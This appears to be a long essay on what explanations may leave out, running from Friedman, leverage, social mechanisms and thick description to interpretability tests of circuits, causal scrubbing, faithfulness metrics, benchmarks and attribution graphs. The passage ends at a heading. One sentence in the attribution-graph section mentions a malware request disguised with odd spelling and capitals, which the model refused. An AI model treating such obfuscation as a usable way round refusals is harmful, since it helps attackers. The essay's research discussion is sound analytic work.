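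Friedman's best argument concerns the wheat market. A completely realistic theory of it would have to include the colour of each trader's hair and eyes, the size of his family, and the kind of soil the wheat grew in. Nobody wants such a theory, so a critic who calls a theory unrealistic must have some way of deciding which omissions matter. For Friedman, an omission matters only if including the missing fact would improve the predictions. An economist who can forecast the price of wheat from the size of the harvest and the price of maize should therefore leave out any further facts that do not improve the forecast.

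Friedman went further and defended assumptions that are plainly false. He suggested that the leaves on a tree are arranged as if each leaf deliberately sought as much sunlight as possible. Leaves do not seek anything, but the hypothesis correctly predicts that they will usually be denser on the sunny side. He wrote that, in general, "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions".

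In *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, Mäki finds that Friedman's essay mixes several inconsistent positions, partly because it uses ambiguous terms such as "unrealistic". A theory of the wheat market is unrealistic if it omits the traders' hair colour, but everything it includes may be true. The hypothesis about leaves is unrealistic because it is false. The wheat example gives a very good reason to accept omissions but no reason to accept falsehoods, which need their own defence. Miłkowski's term "idealisation" is ambiguous in the same way, because he uses it for both omissions and falsehoods.

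The usual objection to false assumptions is that a theory containing them may predict well only until circumstances change. The philosopher Daniel Hausman compares Friedman to someone who buys a used car after a test drive and sees no reason to look under the bonnet. The drive shows how well the car runs today, but the state of the engine is a better guide to how it will run next winter. This matters in economics because governments often ask economists about policies that nobody has tried.

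Facts that explain very little can also predict well, as with shark attacks and ice cream sales. Most American recessions since the 1950s have followed a period when long-term interest rates were lower than short-term ones. Those rates mostly reflected investors' fears of a recession, so they do not explain why the recessions happened. Friedman's rule is therefore more useful to readers who want a forecast than to readers who want to know what caused the event.

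### Leverage

Political scientists have a similar rule for causes. *The Science in Social Science*, the opening chapter of King, Keohane and Verba's textbook *Designing Social Inquiry* (1994), advises researchers to explain "as much as possible with as little as possible". It calls the ratio of effects explained to causes used "leverage", which is high if one or two causes account for many effects.

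They recommend increasing leverage mainly by finding more implications of a hypothesis. For example, one hypothesis is that a meteorite impact caused the extinction of the dinosaurs. If so, rocks from that time should contain unusual amounts of iridium, a metal that is common in meteorites but rare on Earth, and there should be a crater somewhere. Geologists found the iridium, and later a crater of the right age in Mexico. The hypothesis now accounted for three facts instead of one, without becoming more complicated. Similarly, a theory of revolutions should have implications for what revolutionaries say in interviews and how people in small towns react, even if nobody is interested in these for their own sake.

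Choosing which facts to report is not the same as preferring simple theories. King and colleagues define parsimony as the assumption that the world is simple, which they consider only occasionally appropriate in social science. They want a theory to be exactly as complicated as the evidence suggests. The political scientist Michael Coppedge goes further, arguing that we must presume politics is extremely complex until someone proves otherwise.

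Leverage also helps explain why adding exceptions is a bad way to save a theory. Suppose a researcher claims that revolutions happen only during severe depressions, then finds one that happened in a boom. The researcher could say instead that revolutions never happen in good times except where the army is weak, the leaders are repressive, the economy depends on a few products and the climate is warm. King and colleagues call this a fancy way of admitting that the theory is right "except in country x". The new version adds four conditions to cover one more case. Their rule is that a researcher who has seen the data may widen a theory but may not narrow it without collecting new data.

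The main objection to leverage is that nobody has a good way to measure it. Suppose one theory accounts for 30 of 40 elections with two variables, and another accounts for 36 with ten. The first has far more leverage, because it explains 15 elections per variable and the second explains 3.6. But if only the second accounts for the elections that brought dictators to power, most readers would prefer it. The number of variables is also unreliable, because a researcher can combine income, schooling, life expectancy and the size of cities into a single index of "development", turning four variables into one without learning anything new.

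King and colleagues say that there are better and worse ways to study the collapse of East Germany, or how a candidate's position on taxes affects an election, but no method for deciding which of these to study. They do not claim that researchers can use leverage to make that choice. They ask only that a topic matter to people's lives and contribute to some body of research. The first condition is close to value relevance, so researchers still have to apply Weber's criterion to choose a topic before they can apply leverage.

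### Mechanisms

A theory can have high leverage without explaining how its causes produce their effects. Some sociologists, including Hedström and Ylikoski (2010) in *Causal mechanisms in the social sciences*, want an explanation to describe that process, though not all of it. Ylikoski argues in *Micro, Macro, and Mechanisms* that an explanation can omit details of the process that make no difference to the outcome of interest. This criterion applies Woodward's test for relevance to each part of a social process.

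The standard picture of such an explanation comes from the sociologist James Coleman. Ylikoski illustrates it in *Social Mechanisms* with a government job-training programme that precedes a fall in youth unemployment. There are usually too few such figures to show that the programme caused the fall, so Coleman asked for three intermediate steps. The programme must change the situation of some young people, for example by giving them a skill. This change must lead them to act differently, perhaps by applying for better jobs. Their actions must then combine to lower the town's unemployment.

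Coleman thought that social scientists knew least about the last step. Suppose 300 young people complete the training and 200 of them find work. If the town had only 200 vacancies, and untrained people would otherwise have filled them, the programme helped its graduates but did not reduce unemployment. An explanation that described every graduate's success in detail but left out the number of vacancies would be wrong about the programme's effect on the town, even if it was accurate about each person.

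A model by the economist Thomas Schelling shows how people can produce a segregated area that none of them wants. Two kinds of residents live on a chequerboard, and each moves away if fewer than, say, a third of the neighbours are of the same kind. Every move changes the surroundings of the people nearby, some of whom then move too, and the board typically ends up highly segregated. The model also illustrates the rule for leaving out details. An explanation of the segregation can omit the residents' reasons for wanting similar neighbours, because those reasons don't affect the result as long as the residents move under the same conditions. The order in which they move affects where each group ends up but usually not whether the groups separate, so only an explanation of the groups' locations needs to include it.

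Critics say that Coleman's approach reduces society to individuals. Ylikoski replies that it only requires explaining how social facts have their effects through individuals, and that facts about social structure, such as the number of vacancies in the example, still play a central part. He is more worried that some writers loosely call "cumulative advantage", the tendency of those who are ahead to get further ahead, a mechanism, when it is only an outcome that several quite different processes can produce. A 2001 survey found 24 definitions of "mechanism", but this does not worry Ylikoski much, since biologists do very well without an agreed definition of "gene".

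The rule is also less helpful for deciding at what level an explanation should stop. Coleman's explanations stop at people's actions and leave the workings of their minds to psychologists. Ylikoski argues that no level is special. For a psychologist, a friendship is a large-scale fact that needs explaining, while for someone who studies the social network of a whole town, it is one of the small parts. Which details make a difference therefore depends on the outcome being explained, and researchers cannot use the rule to choose that outcome. To apply the rule, they also need to know what would have happened without a given detail. They can test this in Schelling's model by running it a thousand times with different starting positions, but they cannot rerun a real town in the same way.

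### What an act means

Social scientists have to know what an act was before they can ask what difference it made. Geertz (1973), in *The Interpretation of Cultures*, borrows an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys quickly close their right eyes. One has a twitch, and the other is winking at a friend. A third boy parodies the clumsy wink, and may have practised at home in front of a mirror. A camera would record the same movement each time. Ryle called "rapidly contracting his right eyelids" a thin description. A thick description includes what the boy was doing, such as practising a parody of a friend's wink.

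The American anthropologist Clifford Geertz thought that anthropology consists of thick description. On this view, a detail belongs in a report if it helps show what an act meant to the people involved. The report need not be long. "He winked at a friend" is shorter than an account of the muscles in his face, and a film with a thousand frames a second would contain far more detail without showing whether the movement was a wink.

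Geertz's own example is a story he heard in Morocco in 1968 about events in 1912. Raiders robbed a Jewish trader called Cohen and killed two of his visitors. Under a traditional trade pact, Cohen had a right to four or five times the value of the stolen goods. He set off with a sheikh and some armed men, and they seized the flock of the raiders' tribe. The tribe rode out to fight, recognised them, and after long negotiations agreed to pay 500 sheep. The French had recently taken control and banned such pacts. When Cohen came home, they accused him of spying for rebels, imprisoned him and took the sheep.

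A table of livestock thefts might record this as two thefts, one by Cohen's party and one by the French, and in a thin sense it would be right. But a reader could not tell from it why an armed tribe handed over 500 sheep without a fight, or why the French then imprisoned the victim of a robbery. Understanding the handover requires knowing about the pact, and understanding the imprisonment requires knowing that the French could not believe in it.

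King and colleagues accept the central point that without the concept of a wink, even a very precise study of eyelid movements would be useless to a student of society. But they think an interpretation is a hypothesis like any other, and that researchers should test it. One could record every time the boy's eyelid closes, and check whether his friend is looking and responds. They suggest treating the movement's effect as the difference between the friend's response with the movement and his response without it. This effect should be positive for a wink and zero for a twitch.

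That is useful evidence, but a wink's effect is different from its meaning. King and colleagues mention in a footnote that the friend might mistake a twitch for a wink and respond to it. He might also miss a real wink. In either case the researcher would need other evidence of what the boy intended, such as whether he also winks when he is alone.

The story about Cohen is harder to test. It comes from one account, given 56 years after the events, and Geertz admits that an anthropologist's data are "really our own constructions of other people's constructions". A descendant of the raiders or a French officer might have told it very differently. Readers cannot easily tell whether Geertz chose the details that mattered to the participants or the ones that made the best story.

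Thick description also leaves out nearly everything. Geertz describes Cohen's black gown and slippers, but not the weather or the value of the sheep. King and colleagues say that the thickest description is much closer to the most abstract mathematical model than to the full complexity of the world. So anthropologists and economists both simplify.

### The quarrel over nuance

Every account leaves out almost everything, so critics can always complain that something is missing. In *Fuck Nuance* (2015), the sociologist Kieran Healy argues that his colleagues do this far too often. He objects to the demand to make a theory richer by adding another dimension, such as culture, power or emotion, without any rule for how it relates to the rest of the theory. He does not object to careful distinctions.

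Healy's main argument is that theories need abstract concepts, which people form by throwing detail away. The concept of furniture, for example, ignores the differences between chairs and tables. Insisting on putting such differences back undoes the abstraction that made the concept useful. Healy compares this to adding variables to a statistical model just because the share of the variation it explains keeps going up. In an ordinary regression, adding a variable never lowers that share, even if the variable consists of random numbers. With data on 20 towns, 19 columns of random numbers will normally fit any outcome perfectly, even though they have nothing to do with the towns.

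Healy describes three "nuance traps". The first is the fine grain, where a researcher keeps adding facts about a case and ends up with no theory of it. The second is the conceptual framework, which expands until it has a place for every possible finding, so that no finding could refute it. He blames this trap mostly on the sociologist Talcott Parsons. The third is connoisseurship, where some scholars treat their appreciation of complexity as a sign of refinement and imply that anyone who simplifies is a little crude. This criticism is convenient because they can make it of any theory.

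He also thinks blunt theories are more influential, and his example is the economist Gary Becker. Becker defined a crime as any action that puts a person at risk of a penalty. This definition ignores guilt, anger, poverty and almost everything else a novelist would mention, but it let him treat punishment as a kind of price. A one in ten chance of a $500 fine and a one in twenty chance of a $1,000 fine both cost an offender $50 on average, so they should be about equally effective at deterring someone who cares only about the average.

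The historian Timothy Burke, in *Is There a Desert or a Garden Underneath the Kudzu of Nuance?*, likes Healy's essay but is drawn to the other side. He often feels that the important things about human life are in the details of what people lived through, and on some days he learns more from a novel than from social theory. He admits that historians have theories too, since they choose which stories to tell and compress them. But he asks why anyone should prefer one theory to another if not because it describes the world better. People might instead prefer a theory because it applies widely, is easy to remember or gives many people something to work on. The economic model of people as self-interested and calculating does well on all of these criteria, but Burke rejects it because he does not think that people are like that.

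This reply is fair, but it is a complaint that the theory is false, whereas Healy mostly attacks complaints that a theory leaves something out. Becker left out thousands of things, so leaving out guilt is not an objection to his theory unless guilt changes the amount of crime in a way the theory gets wrong. Research on punishment offers such a case. In a 2013 review of the evidence, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the chance of getting caught deters people much more than the severity of the sentence. Someone who calculated only average costs would treat the two fines alike, so a more detailed account of how people think about risk is worth having here.

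Burke's other worry is harder to answer in this way. He suspects that theories about people are usually a prelude to doing something to them, and that whoever applies a theory will force real people to fit it. A government could use an accurate theory of crime to set fines that reduce theft at the lowest cost, and the theory might rightly omit how the fines affect the families who pay them, because that doesn't change the number of thefts. Burke would presumably want a report to include those effects. Healy could reply that they belong in a different report that answers a different question, but more data on theft would not settle which report someone ought to write.

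## How do interpretability researchers test whether an explanation leaves out too much?

Unlike most social scientists, interpretability researchers can check by experiment whether an explanation leaves out too much. They can switch off every part of a network that the explanation omits, run the rest, and see whether it still gives the same answers. Most tests of circuits are versions of this experiment. But the result depends on how researchers switch the parts off, and a circuit can pass while leaving out parts that matter.

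### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed tests that many later studies built on. They studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The natural continuation is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Mary is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues measured performance as the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. Across 100,000 sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

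Wang and colleagues concluded that the network finds the names, rules out the one that appears twice and outputs the other. They traced this procedure to a circuit of 26 of the network's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect the repeated name, and others direct attention away from it. Heads called name movers then copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence. The circuit contains 18% of the heads, but Wang and colleagues give its size as 1.1% because they count each head separately at every token. Neither figure includes the neurons, which they left switched on, although the network cannot do the task without the neurons after the first layer.

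The researchers removed an attention head by replacing its output with its average output over sentences that had the same form but used three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The average preserves the information that a name should come next, but not which name.

Let *F* be the average logit difference, *M* the whole network, and *C* the circuit, with every head outside it removed. The circuit is faithful if |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small. The difference was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the network's performance. This test compares only outputs, so it doesn't show whether the circuit reproduces the network's internal steps.

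The circuit is complete if it also behaves like the network when the same parts are removed from both. For every set *K* of parts of the circuit, |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| should be small. The circuit is minimal if every part *v* affects its behavior, at least after some other parts have been removed. For each *v*, there should be a set *K* of other parts such that |*F*(*C* without *K* and *v*) − *F*(*C* without *K*)| is large.

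A circuit can be faithful to a network and still be incomplete. Suppose a toy network outputs 1 if component A or component B is on, and both are on. The circuit {A} is faithful because the output is still 1 with B switched off. If we remove A from both the network and the circuit, however, the network still outputs 1 because B is on, while the empty circuit outputs 0. This mismatch makes {A} incomplete. The circuit {A, B} is complete because it matches the network whether we remove A, B, both or neither.

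Removing A or B alone changes nothing, so a simple test would count both as unnecessary. Alice's tan raised the same problem, since either Rome or the salon would have been enough, and the definition of minimality solves it in the same way. If we remove B first, removing A changes the output from 1 to 0, so A belongs in the circuit, and by the same reasoning so does B. Removing a third, unconnected component would never change the output, whatever else we removed, so adding it to {A, B} gives a circuit that is faithful and complete but not minimal. Without the minimality requirement, researchers could pass the other two tests by reporting the entire network.

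GPT-2 Small also has backup attention heads. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit.

The circuit passed the easier tests of completeness but failed the hardest one. Its 26 heads form about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole groups of heads, and subsets from a search that added one head at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible. The random subsets and whole groups produced only small mismatches. The search found a mismatch of 3.09, which is 87% of the network's normal logit difference, even though the circuit recovers 87% of the network's performance when nothing is damaged. The worst subsets mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not explain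 them. A simpler circuit without the backup heads was about as faithful and did about as badly in this search, but it also failed the easier tests.

Every head in the circuit passed the minimality test, but some changed the result by only about 1% of the original logit difference. Two other published circuits could lose a fifth of their connections with little effect, according to *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), which examined six circuits.

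It is debatable whether an explanation should include the backups. When Billy's rock breaks a bottle just before Suzy's would have, most people leave Suzy's throw out of the explanation. If we ask why the network output "Mary" this time, a head that would have taken over seems just as irrelevant. But the backups are essential if we ask what the network would do after someone damaged or edited it. A complete circuit must match the network's behavior under damage, so a circuit that fails this test may still be a good explanation of the undamaged network. The distinction is not sharp in practice, because four of the eight backups already behaved much like name movers before Wang and colleagues removed anything.

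An incomplete circuit can also support correct predictions. If the network relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the right name as well should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence about Mary, the right name, in the middle of the text, the network rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence was about John. They acknowledge that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit.

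### Testing the labels as well as the parts

Removing everything outside a circuit does not test whether researchers are right about what the parts inside it do. If Wang and colleagues had mislabelled every head, the circuit would still have recovered 87%. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* proposed a test that also checks the labels.

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation by swapping activations that the explanation treats as interchangeable and measuring how much of the network's performance remains. Suppose a network receives three numbers, and a researcher thinks that component A checks whether the first is above 3, component B does the same for the second, and the network outputs "yes" if either is. If the researcher is right, A's activation should be interchangeable between any two inputs whose first number is above 3. The researcher can run the network on 5, 6, 7 but give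 A the activation it has on 8, 0, 4, and the answer should not get worse. Anything the explanation treats as irrelevant, such as the third number, can come from a random input. Causal scrubbing makes all the swaps that the explanation permits at once, at every level of the network.

Redwood Research swaps activations between inputs because setting them to zero slightly changes the network itself. Later components may depend on an activation's usual size even if they don't use the information in it. Swapping keeps activations within their usual range and removes only their connection to the current input.

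The method gave disappointing results on two small networks. One network checks whether brackets in a sequence are balanced. An explanation made up of a general outline and one detailed claim recovered 88% of the network's performance. Replacing that claim with a second one recovered 84%, and including both recovered 72%. The other network performs induction, which means continuing a pattern that has appeared before. For example, after "Aunt Sally" has appeared once, it predicts "Sally" the next time it reaches "Aunt". A simple version of the standard explanation recovered only 35% of the performance, and the researchers had to add several more routes to reach 86%.

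These percentages are easy to misread because an explanation loses points by being specific. The claim that the output depends somehow on the entire input permits no swaps, so it scores 100%. A high score therefore means that whatever the explanation treats as irrelevant is irrelevant, even if the explanation contains little. An explanation can also inflate its score by leaving out components that suppress a response, because those components only reduce performance on inputs where that response is correct.

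Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later commented that it was by far the most reasonable measure available, and that its results were part of why he and his colleagues stopped working on interpretability. He doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a network that is not a toy. Another commenter replied that the explanation of modular addition had held up quite well under the same kind of test, which is compatible with Shlegeris's claim because the modular addition network is a toy by most standards.

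### Several scores for one circuit

The 87% figure for Wang and colleagues' circuit depends on how they tested it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways and got very different figures. They also compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same.

Researchers must choose which unit to remove. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between attention heads but tested it by removing whole heads. When Miller and colleagues removed connections instead, which fits the description better, the typical score rose well above 100%. Replacing activations with those from another sentence instead of an average lowered the scores, as did removing heads at every token instead of leaving each circuit head on at the tokens where it was supposed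 to act.

A score above 100% means that the circuit's logit difference in favor of the right name is larger than the whole network's. This can happen because some heads reduce that difference. If the heads that increase it contribute 5 and the heads that reduce it subtract 2, the network's difference is 3. A circuit that leaves out the heads that reduce it gets 5, or 167%. In another study, *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), one circuit scored 348% and another 7%.

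The percentage of a network's performance that a circuit recovers also depends on whether researchers average before or after dividing. Suppose the network's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.5. Averaging the differences first gives 3.5 / 4.1, or 85%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which is the more cautious choice here, but an average can hide large errors in both directions. Their circuit matches the network well on average but badly on many individual sentences, and Miller and colleagues found scores in the tens of thousands of percent for some of them.

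Researchers who describe a circuit as a set of connections should test it by removing connections. But what they should put in place of a removed activation depends on what they want to explain. If they want to explain why the network output "Mary" rather than "John", they can use an average over similar sentences, which preserves the information that a name should come next. If they want to explain why it output "Mary" rather than any other word, they can set the activation to zero. This also destroys the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include whatever produces that information.

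Miller and colleagues showed that whether a connection belongs in a circuit can depend entirely on what replaces the information it carries. They used a tiny hand-built network whose correct circuit was known. At each position in a text, the network outputs the share of characters so far that are x's. One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every text. Replacing that information with zeros breaks the network, but swapping in the same information from another text changes nothing. An earlier study had tested three automatic methods for finding circuits that relied on swaps, but had marked them against the circuit found with zeros, and all three appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement for the methods and the answer key, and made all three methods work on connections, every method found exactly the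 right circuit.

### One circuit, two mechanisms

The choice of inputs can hide another kind of omission. Researchers usually average each connection's importance over many examples of a task and keep the most important connections. This produces a single circuit even if the network handles some examples differently from others.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this by deliberately mixing examples of two tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box. They scored circuits in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a scale where 1 means the circuit matches the network and 0 means it does no better than a network with everything removed. A circuit for addition alone scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the boxes. A circuit for the boxes alone scored 0.60 on the boxes and 0.12 on addition. The two tasks evidently use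 different mechanisms. Yet a single circuit from the mixed examples, with the same number of connections, scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes.

About 28% of the connections in the mixed circuit appeared in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the boxes circuit. Someone who did not know about the mixture could easily have taken it for one mechanism. A report that made this mistake would include every important component but omit the fact that different inputs use different components, and a test of faithfulness to outputs cannot detect this omission.

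A single task can mix inputs that need different circuits. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four standard tasks, for example by changing the order of the words or the number of people in a sentence, and checked whether circuits for one variant worked on another. Both circuits transferred in only 43 of 136 pairs. Only one of the two transferred in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7. In one model, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that task but only 0.27 on recalling the eighth.

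Some of these failures may be less serious than they look. All the circuits contained 5% of the network's connections, and larger ones might have transferred better. When a circuit transfers in only one direction, one variant may also need everything the other needs and a little more. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping examples that seem to use similar connections, then looking for a circuit in each group. They treat these groups as hypotheses, since similar patterns of importance do not prove that two examples share a mechanism.

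### A common benchmark

Researchers calculated scores in so many ways that they could hardly tell whether a new method was better than an old one. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), fixed the tasks, inputs and formulas to test different methods in the same way. The tasks are indirect object identification, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions.

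Their measure of faithfulness to outputs compares the circuit, *C*, with both the whole network, *N*, and a network in which everything has been replaced, written ∅:

*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

Here *m* is the difference between the logits of the right answer for the original input and the right answer for an altered input. They remove a component by replacing its activation with the one it has on the altered input. They acknowledge that the altered input largely defines the task. If it replaces one of the original names with a random one, for instance, the circuit has to explain why the network preferred the right name to a random name.

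They calculate *f* for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and combine the results into two scores. The first is the average of *f* over all sizes, which is higher for methods that find components that help the network do the task. The second is the average distance between *f* and 1, which is lower for methods whose circuits behave like the network, including its mistakes. Researchers who want to explain everything a network does need the second score. If *f* is 0.5 over half of the range of sizes and 1.5 over the other half, its average is 1, but its average distance from 1 is 0.5.

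Random circuits scored about 0.75 on distance, as one would expect if they recovered nothing until they contained more than half of the network. Several methods scored 0.02 or 0.03 on indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, but the best score on the harder science questions in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.18. The best method overall estimates each connection's importance from how sensitive the output is to small changes in that connection, measured at several points between the original input and the altered one.

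These results are progress, but the benchmark is not very sensitive to whether a circuit is small enough for a person to follow. Because the score is an average over all circuit sizes, circuits with less than 1% of the connections normally account for only about a hundredth of it. A method could get an excellent score of 0.03 even if its circuits recovered nothing until they contained 3% of the network's connections, which in a large model is far more than anyone could follow.

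Mueller and colleagues also found that measuring the exact effect of removing each connection did not always work best. In one model, this slow method scored 0.49 on indirect object identification, while the quicker estimate scored a better 0.02. They had to use fewer examples for the slow method, which may explain part of the gap. The slow method also has the weakness that the toy network illustrates. If A and B back each other up, removing them one at a time makes both look useless, however accurately one measures the effect.

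A method can match a network's outputs without finding the right connections. To test for this, Mueller and colleagues trained a network to use a known circuit, then calculated the probability that each method would rank a connection inside the circuit above one outside it. Guessing would score 0.5, and the best method scored 0.81. The method that was best overall at matching outputs scored only 0.71.

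Another part of the benchmark tests claims about internal steps. Adding 17 and 25, for example, requires carrying a 1 from the units to the tens. A researcher may think that certain features in a network represent this carried 1. To test this, the researcher can replace the values of those features with their values when the network adds 30 and 47, which requires no carrying. If the claim is right, the network should then answer 32 instead of 42. With features trained for this purpose, Llama 3.1 8B gave the predicted answer 65% of the time in the best layer. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain activations, which is a further reason to doubt that such features are the natural units of a network.

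*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that other researchers improved on the circuit results by combining several methods and filtering out components whose effects varied a lot between examples. Results for internal steps improved with more flexible formulas for translating between activations and concepts. I think this second improvement is harder to interpret, because a flexible enough formula may find a carried 1 in a network that does not use one.

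### Attribution graphs and what they count as missing

The circuits in these tests consist mostly of large components that serve a whole task. Anthropic's attribution graphs, the source of the original diagram of the Dallas answer, instead trace individual features through a single text. Researchers use separate measures for what these graphs leave out.

Ameisen and colleagues first build a replacement model that keeps the network's attention heads but replaces its neurons with features from a transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder predicts the output of a layer's neurons from their input. For a small language model with 18 layers, the largest replacement model had 10 million features and chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test texts. That makes it a poor guide to the original, even though the test texts excluded the easiest cases.

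Researchers correct their feature-based copy of the network for each text they study. They calculate how far the features' predictions are from the neurons' real outputs and add the differences back as error nodes. They also keep the attention patterns the same as in the original network. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the network on that text, but this isn't evidence that the graph explains anything, because the error nodes would produce the match however bad the features were. The more the output depends on error nodes, the less the graph explains, because these nodes have no inputs in the graph and no interpretation.

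Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that does not come from error nodes, with more weight on nodes that influence the answer more. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the answer that one can trace all the way back to the words. Suppose the answer gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and that feature gets 80% of its input from the word "Dallas" and 20% from another error node. The completeness score is then 0.8, and the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Calculating this completeness score, unlike testing circuit completeness, does not involve damaging the network. The score is also different from the completeness standard that the political scientist David Waldner proposed for tracing causes.

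For one real text, the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. With an older kind of transcoder, which covers one layer at a time and tends to produce longer chains, completeness was almost the same at 0.78, but the replacement score fell to 0.37. A chain of four steps that each keep 78% of the influence would give about the same result. Small gaps at each step can therefore compound, leaving an explanation that accounts for little of the path from question to answer.

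Researchers then prune the graph to make it readable, which leaves out more. For one text that ends in a made-up acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70. A stricter setting left 27 nodes and a score of 0.58, while two looser settings left 137 nodes with a score of 0.83 and 236 nodes with a score of 0.87. The first few dozen nodes account for most of the score, but these figures don't show where to stop pruning. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep the graphs manageable.

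The diagrams they publish are even simpler, and they deliberately report no score for these. They often leave out parts that are necessary but "boring", such as features that indicate that a text is a maths problem. This is sensible, since readers can see that for themselves, but it means the scores apply to a larger graph than the one most readers see.

A graph can also get the internal steps wrong, because the features may reach the same activations by a different route. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by changing features and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, where 1 would mean the effects were all ranked correctly. When they compared the whole corrected copy with the original, the effects of changes were reasonably similar one layer later, but the discrepancies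 grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses about particular steps, but much less reliable as an account of everything that follows from a change.

Neither score covers everything that a graph leaves out. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended by choosing B, 1945. The graph traces this choice to a feature that is active just after the correct option, but it doesn't show how the model identified that option as correct, because that depends on which tokens the attention heads attended to. The method takes these attention patterns as given, so the omission does not count as an error. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default. When Haiku makes something up, the reason may be that other features have suppressed its features for being unable to answer.

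Error nodes at least make some failures visible. When someone disguised a request for malicious software with odd spelling and capital letters, Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes for the disguised words were error nodes, so anyone looking at the graph could see that it did not explain the refusal.

According to Knowledge Atlas, a collection of notes on AI research, the graphs gave a satisfying insight for only about 25% of texts, a respectable rate for an exploratory tool. Ameisen and colleagues say they concentrated on cases where the missing information about attention was not much of a problem. Their published examples therefore show what the method can do when it works, but are a poor guide to how much it would explain about a text chosen at random. Anthropic released the software to other researchers in May 2025, and its *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) described the graphs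 as revealing a model's steps "(partially)". Arora and colleagues' later diagrams of Llama avoid the errors of a transcoder by using the network's own neurons, but researchers still have to decide which neurons to leave out.

### Dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to correlate with the photographs. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a one in twenty chance of a false alarm, 10,000 tests will produce about 500 false alarms.

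Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same problem. They gave BERT, an older language model, random weights, so that it had learned nothing. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and checked whether its activations distinguished favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. Several of the main directions in the activations correlated with the reviewers' opinions to a statistically significant degree. A probe, a simple program trained to guess the opinion from the activations, also did better than chance.

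The correlations resemble the salmon result more closely than the probe result does. Some of them are probably false positives, which a correction for the number of tests would remove. The probe may have found real information, because even a random network turns different words, such as "wonderful" and "dreadful", into different activations. But this doesn't show that the network had learned to recognise opinions, or that it used them for anything.

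Méloux and colleagues list similar findings about other methods. For example, sparse autoencoders have found apparently meaningful features in random networks, and a 2025 proof showed that methods for matching a network's internal steps to concepts can, in general, find matches in random networks too. These findings are a good reason to be cautious about the more flexible formulas that did well on the benchmark.

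As an immediate remedy, they suggest also running every method on a copy of the network with random weights and reporting only the results that stand out from that baseline. For probes, this removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. They call this a very low bar, and would also like researchers to report how uncertain an explanation is, as medical trials do for a drug's effect. Readers should know, for example, if a slightly different set of examples would have produced a different circuit.

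A random network is a natural baseline for a probe, but less so for many circuits. With random weights, GPT-2 Small would have no general tendency to prefer "Mary" to "John", so a circuit would have no performance to recover. For a circuit like Wang and colleagues', a more informative baseline is random sets of connections in the trained network, which Mueller and colleagues use. This comparison can rule out the possibility that almost any circuit of the same size would pass, but a rival explanation may still do just as well. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, note that one algorithm can correspond to many circuits and one circuit to many algorithms.

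## How can two explanations of the same network be ranked?

In 2023 two groups of researchers trained the same kind of small network on the same task and published explanations that contradict each other. Each group had studied the weights and activations closely and had run ablations that seemed to confirm its account.

In effect, the network receives two shuffles of five cards and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs. Mathematicians call a set of operations that combine in this way a group, and combining them group multiplication. Addition on a clock with 113 hours is another example of group multiplication.

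### Two accounts of one network

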